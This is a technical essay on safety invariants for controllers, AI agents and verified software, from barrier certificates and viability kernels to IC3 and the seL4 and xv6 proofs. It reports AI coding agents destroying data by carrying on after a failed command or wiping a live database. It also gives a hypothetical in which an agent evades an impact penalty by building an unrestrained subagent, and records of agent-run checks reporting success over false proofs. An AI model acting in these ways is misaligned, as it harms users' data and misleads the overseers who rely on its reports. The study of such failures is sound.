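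Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use a barrier certificate to identify the region from which the baseline controller keeps the system safe. At each check, their switching logic computes which states the advanced controller could reach before the next check, and switches to the baseline controller if any lie outside that region. They applied the method to a water-tank pump and to a car controller that obeys stop signs, and report that it takes less computation than exploring the state space.

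Suppose the car's baseline controller brakes fully, checks come every half second, and the advanced controller may accelerate by up to 3 meters per second squared. A car moving at 20 meters per second could travel 10.4 meters before the next check and reach 21.5 meters per second, at which point it would need another 46.2 meters to stop. The baseline must therefore take over if the wall is less than 56.6 meters away, even though a car that brakes immediately would need only 40 meters. More frequent checks would shrink the gap between these two distances. The certified region also leaves out every state from which only steering would help, so the method may intervene where the least restrictive gate would not.

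Backup control barrier functions use a fallback in a safety filter. Many times a second, the filter simulates what the backup controller would do from the current state, such as four seconds of full braking. The value of h is the smallest safety margin during that simulated run, which must also end in a set that the system is known never to leave, such as standing still. The filter then changes the command just enough to keep h from falling too fast, so it can intervene gradually, whereas Simplex switches controllers outright. Simulating one maneuver is feasible even for machines with far too many variables to compute the kernel.

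### When halting is unsafe

The obvious fallback for an AI agent that acts through software is to stop. The payment agent can always stop safely, because its total s does not change when it makes no payment. The deletion procedure therefore removes nothing in the first round, and every safe state is recoverable. In general, stopping is a safe fallback if the surroundings stay safe when the agent does nothing.

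Stopping is often unsafe in the middle of a job. A drone that shuts down its motors in the air falls. If an agent is moving a shop's customer records to a new table, copying each batch and then deleting it from the old one, halting halfway leaves half the customers in each table, and software that reads only one table won't find the rest. A trading agent that has bought 100,000 dollars' worth of shares with 20,000 dollars of its owner's money and a loan for the rest can't make the position safe by ceasing to trade, because a 20% fall in the price would still wipe out the owner's money.

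In each case, somebody can arrange the fallback before the agent takes the first risky step. A database transaction applies all of its changes or none of them, so an agent that halts partway leaves the old table as it was. Without a transaction, the agent can copy and check every record before anyone deletes the old table. The trading agent can place an order that sells the shares automatically if the price drops to a set level (though a sudden fall can skip past that level), and the drone can carry a separate landing program. A gate that keeps the agent inside the kernel would allow the first step only if every later state left a way to finish or undo the job. If the gate may halt the agent at any moment, a simpler program or a person has to be able to finish or undo the job without the agent.

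Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, apply Aubin's theory to AI agents. Their controller can keep its current restrictions, tighten them, or stop the agent. They prove that the viability kernel is never empty, because stopping is always admissible. But the state in this theorem describes only the agent's behavior as the governance system tracks it, so the theorem does not show whether stopping leaves a database or an open position in a safe state. They treat the stronger claim, that tightening alone can keep an agent within bounds, as a hypothesis and leave the experiments to later work.

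### A folder that did not exist

Agents have already destroyed data permanently. According to Slashdot, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security firm Cyware, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI in July 2025 to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename each file to the folder's name. Each file therefore overwrote the one before it, and only one survived. Attempts to undo the moves failed. The account comes from Gupta himself, who also posted what he described as the full session transcript.

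Unlike the driver, the agent could still have stopped safely until just before the second move. When the folder command failed, all the files were intact. The first move only gave one file the wrong name, which renaming would have fixed. The second move destroyed data. The kernel therefore contained every state before the loss, and a gate needed to check only one step ahead. But it had to check from the true state of the disk, which had no folder, rather than the state the agent assumed. A rule such as "never replace an existing file without keeping a copy" would have prevented the loss.

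A gate also has to predict correctly what a command will do. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5, working on a personal website, ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it clears before use. The agent had given it the live database, so the command reset all 22 tables. The agent then wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, but stopping could no longer prevent the reset. The developer was able to restore most of the data from backups and other sources.

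Whether a deletion is final depends on the service that carries it out. In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, through a call to its cloud provider, Railway. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the founder at first believed the data was lost, but that Railway then recovered it, apparently in full. At the time, a deletion made through Railway's API took effect immediately, while one made from its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that the 48-hour window now applies to both.

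This change makes the kernel larger without changing the agent. It also creates a state in which halting is unsafe. While a deletion is pending, the data still exists, but it will disappear unless somebody cancels the deletion in time. If only the agent was watching, stopping it makes the loss certain.

### Recoverability without a list of harms

The kernel is defined relative to a set of unsafe states, which someone has to specify. The list is short for a car, but nobody can write a complete one for an agent with access to a company's computers, so several researchers have tried to measure irreversibility instead.

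Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, penalize an agent for making states unreachable. Let R(x, s) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it cannot. (A refined version gives less credit the longer the journey takes.) With n states in total, the penalty for being in state x is

(1/n) · Σₛ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0),

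where b is a baseline state for comparison. Suppose a cleaning robot can be in the left or right half of a room, and a vase in the room can be whole or broken, which makes four states. If the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four. Once it is broken, the robot can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Nobody had to tell the robot that vases matter.

Choosing the baseline b is difficult. If b is the starting state, the penalty also covers irreversible changes that other people make, so the agent has a reason to prevent them. In one of the paper's tests, a person is about to eat sushi from a conveyor belt, and an agent with this baseline takes the sushi away. If b is the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks, then puts the vase back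 because it would have broken without the agent.

The "stepwise" baseline in the title compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, which removes both incentives. But it fails when harm comes later. Suppose an agent has to open a door to leave the house, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. If the penalty looks ahead, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. One step later, the vase would break anyway if the agent did nothing, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

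Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020) proposes a penalty based on goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. For each goal, the method estimates how well the agent could achieve it after the proposed action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the average size of the difference. It applies to gains as well as losses, so it penalizes an agent that disables its off switch for its new ability to pursue other goals, whereas relative reachability penalizes only lost options. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the agent can avoid the penalty by building a second agent to pursue the real task without restraint. The second agent also restricts the first just enough to keep its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals unchanged.

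Even without these counterexamples, neither measure would provide a guarantee like the kernel's. Both subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for an irreversible act. A designer could set a hard limit on the penalty instead, but would then have to decide how much irreversibility is acceptable. Nearly every action makes some exact state unreachable, and counting unreachable states penalizes deleting the only copy of a thesis no more than deleting a temporary file.

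### Learning which states are recoverable

Recent work on viability in reinforcement learning starts again from a designer's definition of failure and tries to learn the rest. Massiani and coworkers study agents that earn a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied their choices are. If an agent chooses only viable actions, those that keep it inside the kernel, its entropy in a given state is at most the natural logarithm of the number of viable actions. This limit is 1.39 for four viable actions and zero for one. An agent that adds up the bonus over time therefore tends to avoid states with only one viable action. In a grid world with a cliff, a larger bonus led to a slower path to the goal, farther from the edge.

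Massiani and colleagues prove that a penalty for failure can approximate a ban on unviable actions as closely as one likes. No finite penalty reproduces the ban exactly, because an agent with an entropy bonus always gives unviable actions some probability. But above a certain finite penalty, the agent's most likely action in each state is the same as under the ban. Their evidence that such agents also withstand disturbances to their actions is experimental.

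In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns the safety filter as well. The method starts with a definition of failure and some initial data. It trains a model of how the system moves, then trains a filter inside this model to avoid both failures and regions where the model is uncertain. As the agent collects more data, the uncertain regions shrink and the filter permits more actions. The researchers tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. The method had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the methods they compared it with, and at most one per run on the cart. An otherwise similar learner without a filter earned higher rewards on both tasks.

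These results do not establish an invariant. The filter is only as good as the learned model, and it approximates a weaker definition of viability than Aubin's. The weaker definition requires the system to stay safe with high probability for a limited number of steps, because the noise is unbounded and could eventually push the system out of any safe region.

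## How are inductive invariants found for chips and operating-system kernels?

Engineers know exactly how each step changes the state of a chip or an operating-system kernel, so they don't have to learn a model from data, as they might for a walking robot. But these systems are large. A kernel has thousands of lines of code, and checking by hand that every line preserves a condition is impractical, so engineers leave the step test to a program called a solver.

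To test a candidate invariant I, the solver receives a formula that is true when I holds in a state x, a permitted step leads from x to x′, and I fails in x′. The solver searches for values of x and x′ that make the formula true. If there are none, I passes the step test. Otherwise, the solver returns the values it found, which are a counterexample to induction. A SAT solver can do this for circuits, where every variable is a bit. Programs also contain integers and arrays, so they need an SMT solver, which is more general.

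### Two devices on one bus

Suppose that two devices on a chip, A and B, share a bus (a set of wires for data) and must never drive it at the same time. The circuit has four latches, each of which stores one bit. Latches pA and pB record which device has approval to go next, and gA and gB record which device is driving the bus now. An 8-bit counter n counts clock ticks and returns to 0 after 255. That makes 12 bits and 4,096 states. All bits start at 0, and at each tick the latches change as follows:

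- pA′ = reqA
- pB′ = reqB and not reqA
- gA′ = pA
- gB′ = pB

Here reqA and reqB are the devices' requests, which can take any values. If both devices request the bus at once, A gets it. The property P, "gA and gB are not both 1", is true in every reachable state but is not inductive. For example, a solver might return the state pA = pB = 1, gA = gB = 0, n = 37, which satisfies P but leads to both devices driving the bus one tick later.

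One remedy is k-induction, which Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck introduced in 2000. Its step test checks whether k good states in a row, instead of just one, must be followed by another good state. A separate check covers the first k states of every run. For this circuit, k = 2 is enough because no state leads to pA = pB = 1, so such a state can't be the second of two consecutive states.

Adding a stall signal that freezes the four latches while the counter keeps running leaves the circuit safe, but k-induction then fails for every k. From the state pA = pB = 1, the circuit can stall for any number of ticks, with P true throughout, and then let both devices onto the bus. Sheeran and coworkers' full method also requires the k states to be all different, which guarantees that some k works in any finite system. But the running counter keeps the stalled states different for 256 ticks, so the proof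 first succeeds at k = 257. With a 32-bit counter, k would have to exceed four billion.

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one widely used checker, describes the same obstacle in software. When a program has complicated loops, k-induction may fail to prove a true property without the help of a second invariant. In our example, "pA and pB are not both 1" would be enough, but a person has to come up with it.

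### How IC3 finds the missing condition

IC3, which Bradley published in 2011 and which others call property-directed reachability, finds such conditions automatically. It maintains a sequence of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called frames. F₀ describes the starting states. Every state that the system can reach within i steps satisfies Fᵢ, though unreachable states may satisfy it as well. On the circuit with the stall signal, the algorithm could run like this:

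1. It checks that the starting state is safe and that no single step from it breaks P. It then sets F₁ to P.
2. It asks the solver for a state in F₁ that has an unsafe successor. The solver returns pA = pB = 1, gA = gB = 0, n = 37.
3. It asks whether the starting state can lead to that state in one step. It can't, so F₁ may exclude the state.
4. Excluding this one state would leave 767 others with the same fault. The algorithm therefore drops the 12 bit values one at a time, and checks after each whether the larger group of states still excludes the start and is still out of reach within one step. The values of gA, gB and n turn out not to matter. It can't drop pA = 1, because the circuit enters a state with pB = 1 as soon as B alone makes a request, and for the same reason it can't drop pB = 1. The result is the clause "pA = 0 or pB = 0", which excludes 1,024 states at once.
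5. It adds the clause to F₁ and repeats the question from step 2. This time the solver finds nothing.
6. It opens F₂, again starting from P, and tests whether the clause still holds one step after any state in F₁. It does, because new approvals never go to both devices and a stall only copies the old values. F₂ therefore gets the clause too and is now identical to F₁.

Every step from F₁ leads into F₂. Since F₁ and F₂ are equal, no step leads out of F₁, so F₁ is an inductive invariant. *Agentic-IC3* (2026) gives the general rule that the search ends with a proof when two neighboring frames become equivalent.

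Step 4 depends on the order in which the algorithm drops bits. If it had dropped pA and pB first, it could have ended with a clause about the counter, such as "the fours bit of n is 0". That clause is true for the first tick but false by the fourth. The algorithm would detect this when it tried to carry the clause into F₂, and would have to keep searching. Much current research is about making such choices better. *A-IC3* (2026), for example, uses machine learning to guide them.

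If the state in step 3 has a predecessor in the earlier frame, IC3 tries to exclude that predecessor first. Working backward this way, it sometimes reaches the starting state. If the designer had forgotten the words "and not reqA", for example, the solver would find that the starting state leads to pA = pB = 1 when both devices make requests at once, and the algorithm would report a run of three states that ends in a collision. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) describes the two possible outcomes as a trace that an engineer can replay, which shows that the design is unsafe, and an inductive invariant that another program can check, which shows that it is safe.

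### Results on real circuits, and the limits in theory

*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports the results of the 13th edition of a contest in which research groups run their checkers on the same problems. The bit-level safety track had 330 problems, and each checker had an hour per problem on a 16-core machine. The organizers had already discarded any problem that every entrant solved within ten seconds. The winner, rIC3 from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, solved 274 problems (83%), finding a fault in 99 designs and proving the other 175 safe. On designs that also contain memory arrays, the best checker solved only 165 of 310. These results don't show how large a chip the method can handle, because they count problems rather than latches.

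For bit-level problems, an answer counted only if a separate program could confirm it, which is a sensible precaution because model checkers are complicated programs. Across the bit-level tracks, Preiner and colleagues list 9 incorrect certificates among 992 proofs and 23 incorrect traces among 833. All 274 of rIC3's answers in the safety track passed this check.

No known algorithm handles every circuit quickly. A circuit with n latches has 2ⁿ states, and deciding whether it can reach a bad one is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem can be solved using memory polynomial in the size of the circuit, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory can be translated into it. Checking a proposed invariant is easier, since it takes a single query to a SAT solver. If every safe circuit had a reasonably short invariant, one could decide safety by guessing the invariant and checking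 it, and PSPACE would equal a class that most complexity theorists believe is smaller. Some safe circuits therefore probably have no short invariant.

For programs with unlimited memory, safety is undecidable. Adding a forbidden action to the end of any harmless program creates a new program that is safe exactly when the original never finishes. A method that decided safety for all programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. But these limits apply to methods that must work for every system. An engineer needs a proof for only one system, and can design that system to make the proof easier.

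### The seL4 proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A microkernel contains only what cannot run anywhere else, while file systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs. Researchers in Sydney built the microkernel seL4 to verify it. On July 29, 2009, they completed a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves only as its specification describes.

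The kernel does nothing until an event occurs, such as a request from a program or a signal from a device. Sewell explains in *Dividing Big-Step* that it has a small number of event handlers, each of which always returns, so each can be modeled as a function from one state to the next. The proof shows that if the states of the C code and the specification match before an event, they still match after both have handled it. This match between states is therefore an inductive invariant of the pair.

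The match isn't inductive on its own, however. The proof also needs facts such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. If two did, a handler that wrote to one would silently change the other and break the match. This never happens, but the proof has to rule it out. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved the match in two stages, with an executable model between the specification and the C code. The first stage took 8 of the proof's 11 person-years, and 80% of that stage went into invariants, which is about 6.4 person-years, or more than half of the whole proof.

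In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) reports that the original proof had 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. It took 11 person-years, or about 20 including reusable tools. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser also cites a finding that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If that held at larger sizes, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would take 1,100 person-years. Dividing a system into independent modules reduces the effort, but a microkernel's functions depend on each other too much to be separated this way.

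The 2009 proof assumed that the assembly code, the start-up code, the compiler and the hardware all worked correctly. For two processor families, the team later removed the assumption about the compiler by using a tool that proves that the machine code behaves as the C code specifies. The proof still does not cover processor faults or physical tampering. Coverage also depends on the configuration. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in its *seL4 News* and in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. "Security" refers to proofs that the kernel keeps programs isolated from each other, and the "fast path" is optimized code for the most common requests.

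| Configuration | Proofs complete | Not yet complete |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | C code, machine code, security | |
| 64-bit Arm | C code, security | machine code |
| 64-bit RISC-V | C code, machine code, security | fast path |
| 64-bit x86 | C code | fast path, machine code, security |
| Real-time scheduling | C code on RISC-V | Arm |

All of these proofs are for a single processor core. Work on a multicore version continues.

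The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, in more than 15 years of testing and use. This record is more convincing because developers found small defects in every category of unverified code over the same period, including start-up code and assumptions about hardware. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation released version 17.0.0 to fix problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of these problems.

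### Several computers at once

Computers that work together over a network are harder to verify, because messages can arrive late, twice or never, and the state includes every message still in transit. In *IronFleet* (2015), Hawblitzel and colleagues at Microsoft Research first proved invariants of a protocol in which each computer's action counts as one indivisible step, then proved that the code on each computer follows the protocol. They spent about 3.7 person-years verifying two systems this way, a library that keeps copies of a service consistent and a store for shared data. They also proved that the systems eventually answer requests (a liveness property) under stated assumptions about the network.

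### What made these proofs possible

A proof can describe a kernel's entire state, which consists of memory, registers and devices. Processor manuals specify what each instruction does, and formal versions exist for RISC-V and Arm. The kernel offers a fixed set of operations, so the step test has a finite list of cases. A kernel resembles the payment agent in these respects, since the agent's state is one number and only one kind of action changes it.

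The designers also made choices that made the proof easier. For example, seL4 never allocates memory for itself as it runs. As Heiser explains, a program that wants the kernel to create an object has to supply the memory, so the kernel can't run out and the proof doesn't need to cover that case.

A recent proof suggests that this last kind of help is no longer essential. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching and that was not written with verification in mind. It has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs on several cores and includes a file system that must survive power failures. AI agents in Anthropic's Claude Code wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of proof under the researchers' direction. The project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework. The theorem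 covers several things that seL4's does not, including multiple cores and start-up code, but it doesn't prove liveness or show that one process cannot read another's data.

The xv6 proof must also cover every possible user program, including malicious ones. It considers every instruction that the processor might execute in user mode and shows that afterward either the invariant still holds or control has passed to the kernel. The first version of this invariant required the core to be awake. It failed the step test because RISC-V has an instruction that lets a user program put the core to sleep. This counterexample was reachable but harmless, since the next timer interrupt wakes the core. The researchers therefore weakened the invariant to allow it.

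Other failed proofs exposed real faults. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, including several that could crash the kernel. They also found an error in the official RISC-V model, the world model on which the whole proof relies, even though its semantics are as exact as a world model's can be. In that model, one core could restore a memory mapping that another core had just deleted.

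### How well AI systems write invariants and proofs

Finding invariants for short programs is largely a solved problem. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) collects the results. Given 106 small C programs, GPT-3.5 found correct loop invariants for 50.5% with a basic prompt and 15 attempts, and for 84.9% with additional help that included feedback from the verifier. More recent reasoning models, combined with a solver, solved all 133 problems in a standard benchmark. The model doesn't have to be reliable. In the arrangement that *ESBMC* describes, the solver tests each invariant the model proposes, so a bad guess wastes time but can't make a false proof succeed.

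Large systems came later. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* still used a seL4 theorem with a three-step human proof to show where language models fail. Two reasoning models recognized the setting but couldn't apply a standard proof command correctly, even after several rounds of error messages. The xv6 proof appeared about half a year later. Then Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, assigned one agent to each function of a 20,000-line program that reads X.509 certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. Within hours, the agents ruled out nearly all potential runtime errors, such as invalid memory accesses. Experts had needed months for the same program, and earlier automatic methods had managed about 1,000 lines. The result does not show that the program accepts the right certificates.

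Many of these researchers now call specifications the bottleneck, but they use "specification" to mean two things. One is a function's internal contract, which states what the function needs and what it guarantees. Lin and colleagues use the word in this sense. A wrong contract delays the proof but doesn't compromise the final theorem, because the proof fails until somebody corrects the contract.

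Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing internal specifications and invariants took longer than anything else. When they set a goal they did not fully understand, agents could add lemmas for days without getting closer to it. For the file system, the agents found invariants strong enough to prevent crashes, such as limits on the number of links to a file. But these invariants did not connect the blocks on the disk with the files they represent, so the researchers had to require ones that did. Given precise specifications, the agents wrote the proofs well. At least for xv6, finding the right invariant is still a large part of the work, as it was for seL4, and people still do some of it.

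The other kind of specification describes what the whole system should do. A mistake here is more dangerous because the proof can still succeed. Late in the xv6 project, the researchers discovered that their theorem about power failures was vacuous because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after each failure, so no data could ever be lost. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read it in full. They learned of the problem only when they asked whether every part of the project was finished. In the completed work, the main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, in addition to the roughly 21,000-line processor model. Anyone who wants to know exactly what the theorem means has to read those definitions, which are about 70% as long as the kernel.

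Other projects report similar failures. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software and a verifier confirmed 49,280 proof obligations, but some defects survived, including an encoder that worked for only one set of parameters. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), whose agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 5.5, describes a validator that reported full success even though its semantics allowed a false proof through. The agents' own checks had passed each time, and only independent reviews and tests found the errors.

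The best measurement comes from *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which attached formal specifications and proofs to 500 real bug reports from software projects. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, fixed 85.0% of the bugs without a specification and 95.1% when the researchers supplied a correct one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually constrained only part of the required behavior, so a wrong program could satisfy them. The researchers wrote their own specifications using the correct fix, which nobody has for a new bug.

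## How many variables can a barrier function handle?

Control engineers often describe barrier functions as a method for low-dimensional systems, meaning systems whose state has few variables. A cart on a track has two, its position and its speed. A standard model of a quadrotor drone has twelve, with three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. The invariant in the seL4 proof covers every bit of a computer's memory, which can be billions of bits, so it isn't obvious why twelve variables should be a problem.

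Using a barrier function takes little computation, because a safety filter evaluates it at one state at a time. Finding the function and proving that it meets its conditions at every one of infinitely many states takes much more. Engineers mainly do this with polynomials, grids or neural networks, and the computation each requires grows differently with the number of state variables.

### Sums of squares

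It is hard in general to check that a polynomial is never negative, but a sum of squares obviously isn't. For the damped spring's second certificate, the tilted ellipse, the rate of change without a push is −(x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²). Since

x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² = (x₁ + x₂/2)² + ¾x₂²,

B never rises, and this one identity covers every state.

A computer can search for such identities. Let z be the list of all monomials (products of variables, such as x₁ or x₁x₂) up to half the polynomial's degree. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals zᵀQz for some symmetric matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues. The unknowns are the coefficients of B and the entries of Q, and comparing coefficients gives linear equations relating them. Solving for these unknowns is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

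Each barrier condition has to hold only in part of the state space. *Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) shows how to express this. Suppose the unsafe states are those with g(x) ≥ 0. The search requires B = ε + σ₀ + σ₁g, where ε is a small positive number and σ₀ and σ₁ are sums of squares. In an unsafe state, no term on the right is negative, so B is at least ε.

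A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n+d choose d) coefficients. For degree 4, the numbers are:

| Variables | Coefficients | Distinct entries of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 120 |
| 10 | 1,001 | 2,211 |
| 50 | 316,251 | 879,801 |

*DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) gives the last row as an example. It puts the practical limit for degree 4 or 6, without special structure, at roughly "a handful or a dozen variables". The number of coefficients grows steeply with the number of variables, but not exponentially. At degree 4, doubling a large number of variables multiplies the coefficients by about 16. Raising the degree also adds many coefficients. If the equations of motion contain cubic terms, a barrier of degree 4 leads to a condition of degree 6, which in 50 variables has more than 32 million coefficients.

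Unknown parameters can also add variables. *Data-Driven Safety Verification using Barrier Certificates and Matrix Zonotopes* (2025) considers a linear system known only from measurements, so the unknown entries of its matrices become extra variables in the polynomials. By the paper's formula, a system with five state variables and one input needs 41 variables. The first formulation was intractable beyond two state variables, but a reworked version produced a degree-5 barrier for a system with five state variables.

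Semidefinite solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so their answers satisfy the equations only approximately. Rounding can break the spring's first certificate, B = x₁² + x₂² − 4, just as even a gentle push did. If a tiny error turns the coefficient of x₁² into 1 + δ, then B' becomes 2δx₁x₂ − 2x₂², which is positive whenever x₂ lies between 0 and δx₁. The tilted ellipse tolerates both small errors and small pushes.

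The errors can be larger. Dai and colleagues used a common tool, SOSTOOLS, to find a barrier for a system with only two variables. The tool reported success and no numerical problems, but a plot showed the system's motion crossing the curve B = 0 toward the unsafe set. In their experience, false certificates become more likely as the matrix and the degree grow, so they recommend checking each result with exact algebra. Their exact checker usually finishes within seconds for fewer than five variables and degrees up to 6, but the worst-case time for exact methods is doubly exponential in the number of variables. In one example with three variables and two modes, the search took 4 seconds and the exact check took 20 seconds.

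### A grid over the state space

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the viability kernel itself. It gives each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin the system will ever have from there if the controller always makes the best choice and any disturbance is as bad as possible. The kernel is the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0. For the car driving toward a wall, the margin is the distance to the wall, and V = d − v²/10.

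Few systems have such a formula, so a computer usually covers the state space with a grid. It sets V at each grid point to the present margin, then repeatedly replaces V with the smaller of that margin and the best value the controller can guarantee one step later, until the values stop changing. This is the deletion procedure with margins in place of yes-or-no answers. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the method handles general nonlinear motion and bounded disturbances, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

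With 100 points per dimension, the car needs 10,000 grid points and a system with six variables needs 10¹². At four bytes per point, one copy of V for the six-variable system would take four terabytes. The quadrotor would need 10²⁴ points. Using 50 points per dimension cuts the six-variable grid by a factor of 64, but a coarser grid may miss a narrow obstacle. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) calls the grid method practically intractable beyond five dimensions, and the phrase "only for low-dimensional systems" fits this method best.

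In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that learns an approximate V. They demonstrated it on a nine-dimensional problem with several vehicles that must not collide and a ten-dimensional one with a narrow passage. But the network can be wrong at unchecked states. The 2023 paper corrects for this by sampling, which gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of one for every state.

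### Training a network, then proving it right

A neural network can also serve as the barrier function. The training program samples states, measures how badly the network violates the barrier conditions there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violations. Meeting the conditions at every sampled state is not a proof, because they must also hold between the samples. A verifier therefore searches the whole state space for a violation. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the network is trained again.

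Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the state space into regions and is linear on each. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that examining only the regions the edge runs through is enough to check whether the motion can cross it. They applied this to 24 trained networks for systems with two to six variables, verifying 17 and proving the other 7 wrong, in times from 4 seconds to 8.6 hours.

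Network size affected these times at least as much as dimension did. For a linear system with four variables, a network with 16 neurons took 10 seconds to check and one with 48 took 2.8 hours. For the six-variable system, a network with two layers of 8 neurons took six minutes, while one with a single layer of 20 took 5.5 hours.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces exact checking with upper and lower bounds on the network and its gradient, calculated over small pieces of the state space. The method splits any piece where the bounds are too loose to be conclusive. It certified all six test functions, taking between 2 seconds and 36 minutes for each. An SMT solver took more than 300 times as long on two of the six and ran out of time on two others.

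In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) verify the barrier as they train it. Their program passes whole sets of states through the network, bounds the values that those states could produce, and penalizes the worst one. Once the penalty reaches zero, the bounds prove that the barrier is valid. They trained ten networks for each of 13 systems and compared the results with those of FOSSIL, which alternates training and verification, and PRoTECT, which uses sums of squares. The table gives average times for five of the systems, with the success rate where it was below 100%.

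| System | Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential terms | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | cannot handle it |
| Linear | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Linear | 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70%) | 7.7 s |
| Linear | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80%) | 67.8 s |
| Not polynomial | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | cannot handle it |

The sum-of-squares tool's running time grew about ninefold with every two variables added. Set-based training showed no such growth, and its slowest case had only two variables. Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that the kind of network a system needs depends more on the system's dynamics than on its number of variables. They reached a perfect success rate only with a suitable network for each system. On the linear system with four variables, the deepest of the three networks they tried passed in only 30 to 50% of runs.

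Among systems without special structure, the largest verified in this recent work on learned barriers has nine variables. Language models have not yet raised that number. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) uses them to propose barriers for systems with two to five variables.

Demonstrations on more complicated machines often rely on tests instead of verification. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) reports verification results for two craft that move in a plane. For a quadrotor, it reports simulated flights around one to four spherical obstacles, from 12 starting points on each of 24 maps. Although such flights can reveal a collision, they can't prove that none will occur. Researchers have also trained barriers on the internal states of language models, which have thousands of dimensions, but the set of states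 treated as unsafe is itself an estimate.

### What makes large systems tractable

Linear systems are the simplest exception. If a linear system is stable, some quadratic function falls along every trajectory, as the tilted ellipse's function does for the spring. Finding one for n variables takes about n³ arithmetic operations, which a laptop can manage when n is 1,000. One must still check that a level of this function separates the starting states from the unsafe ones.

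*SCORE* (2026) shows how methods perform when they ignore this structure. The researchers built stable linear systems in which every variable affects every other, and gave several methods ten minutes to certify a region from which the system returns to rest. Neural networks combined with SMT solvers failed beyond 2 variables, and sums of squares reached their limit at 20. The researchers' own statistical method handled 500. Ordinary linear algebra can determine whether such a system is stable at any of these sizes, so the first two limits come from the methods, not the problem.

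*Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions* (Bak, Tran and Johnson, 2018) handles the largest number of variables. Its method calculates only the parts of the motion that matter for the safety question, but it checks safety only at specific time steps, so it doesn't provide an invariant.

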